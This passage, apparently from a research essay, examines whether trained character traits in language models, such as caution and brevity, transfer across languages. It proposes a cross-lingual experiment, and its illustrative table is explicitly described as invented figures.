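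It is also doubtful that the model that stayed brief across seven languages lost its habit of asking Socratic questions. *Behavioral Reprogramming of Open-Weights Models* gives Slovak as the source language for the training, and reports the share of ten replies per language that ended in a question mark. The share was 60 per cent in Spanish, 30 in English and zero in Slovak, so the test didn't find the trait even in the language it was supposed to transfer from. The paper attributes the zeros in German and Portuguese to linguistic distance, but Portuguese is very close to Spanish, which had the highest score. With only ten replies per language, each about three to six words long, the pattern could be largely chance, so it is weak evidence against the idea that content persists better than manner.

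Different norms can also hide a trait, since an indirect warning in Hindi may be as clear to its reader as a blunt one in English. Researchers have to ask Hindi speakers what they would do after reading the reply to tell whether the model is still cautious in Hindi.

### The experiment that is missing

Researchers could run the missing experiment with a model whose pretraining checkpoints are public, such as OLMo-3 or the more multilingual Apertus. The trait could be caution about other people's money and safety, because it should show up in advice as well as tone.

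Researchers would first test the base model, giving it a few sample dialogues so that it answers like an assistant. They would then give it ordinary instruction training in English, without training in any particular character, and keep one copy as a control. A second copy would go through the three stages of Open Character Training in English. A third would go through the same stages in Hindi, to show how cautious the model can become in Hindi when trained directly. A program would remove any Hindi from the English training data, and none of the examples would mention leases or business plans.

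All the models would then take the earlier test with a strong bakery plan and a weak one. The strong plan matters because a model that tells everyone to wait isn't usefully cautious. These invented figures show how often each model advises the owner of the weak plan to wait.

| Model | English requests (%) | Hindi requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Control without character training | 40 | 30 |
| Cautious character, trained in English | 80 | 60 |
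| Cautious character, trained in Hindi | 70 | 65 |

The English training raised caution by 40 points in English and by 30 in Hindi. After the training, the Hindi warning rate was 60 per cent, but the control shows that half of those warnings would have been there anyway. The Hindi rate was still 20 points below the English one. Most of that gap must have a cause other than shallow training, because even the model trained directly in Hindi reached only 65 per cent.

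Weak comprehension would be one possible explanation. The researchers could check by asking each model, in Hindi, whether the forecast allows for cancellations. If a model can't answer, its failure to warn the owner is weak evidence about its character.

Tone needs to be measured separately, which the researchers could do with the four-text design and native speakers' ratings. Faulty translations could still distort the results, so Won and Hu repeated their analysis using only the questions that kept almost the same meaning after being translated and then translated back. Only 139 of their 600 questions passed in Japanese, compared with 463 in Spanish, but the models' choices between confronting someone and finding a less direct route shifted in the same direction in all 12 languages.

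To test whether the model is translating from English, the researchers could add a harmless catchphrase to the English training, such as opening every reply with "Let's put the kettle on." If the Hindi replies contain both the warning and the catchphrase, the model may be translating its English replies whole. If only the warning appears, the caution has carried over without the wording that accompanied it in training. The researchers could then have the model reason in Hindi and check whether the warning still appears.

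The same set-up could test the persona selection model. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) distinguishes a statement like "I am risk-averse", which is evidence about a character, from a rule that applies to one situation. One copy of the model could therefore be trained on statements that it is cautious, and another on rules such as "When a loan is large, I advise waiting." If the theory is right, the first copy should keep more of its caution in Hindi and in unfamiliar decisions. Both copies would need plenty of training, because the Gemma model in the risk-aversion study improved only after more than about two million tokens. If a copy showed no caution in Hindi after a short run, the training might just have stopped too early.
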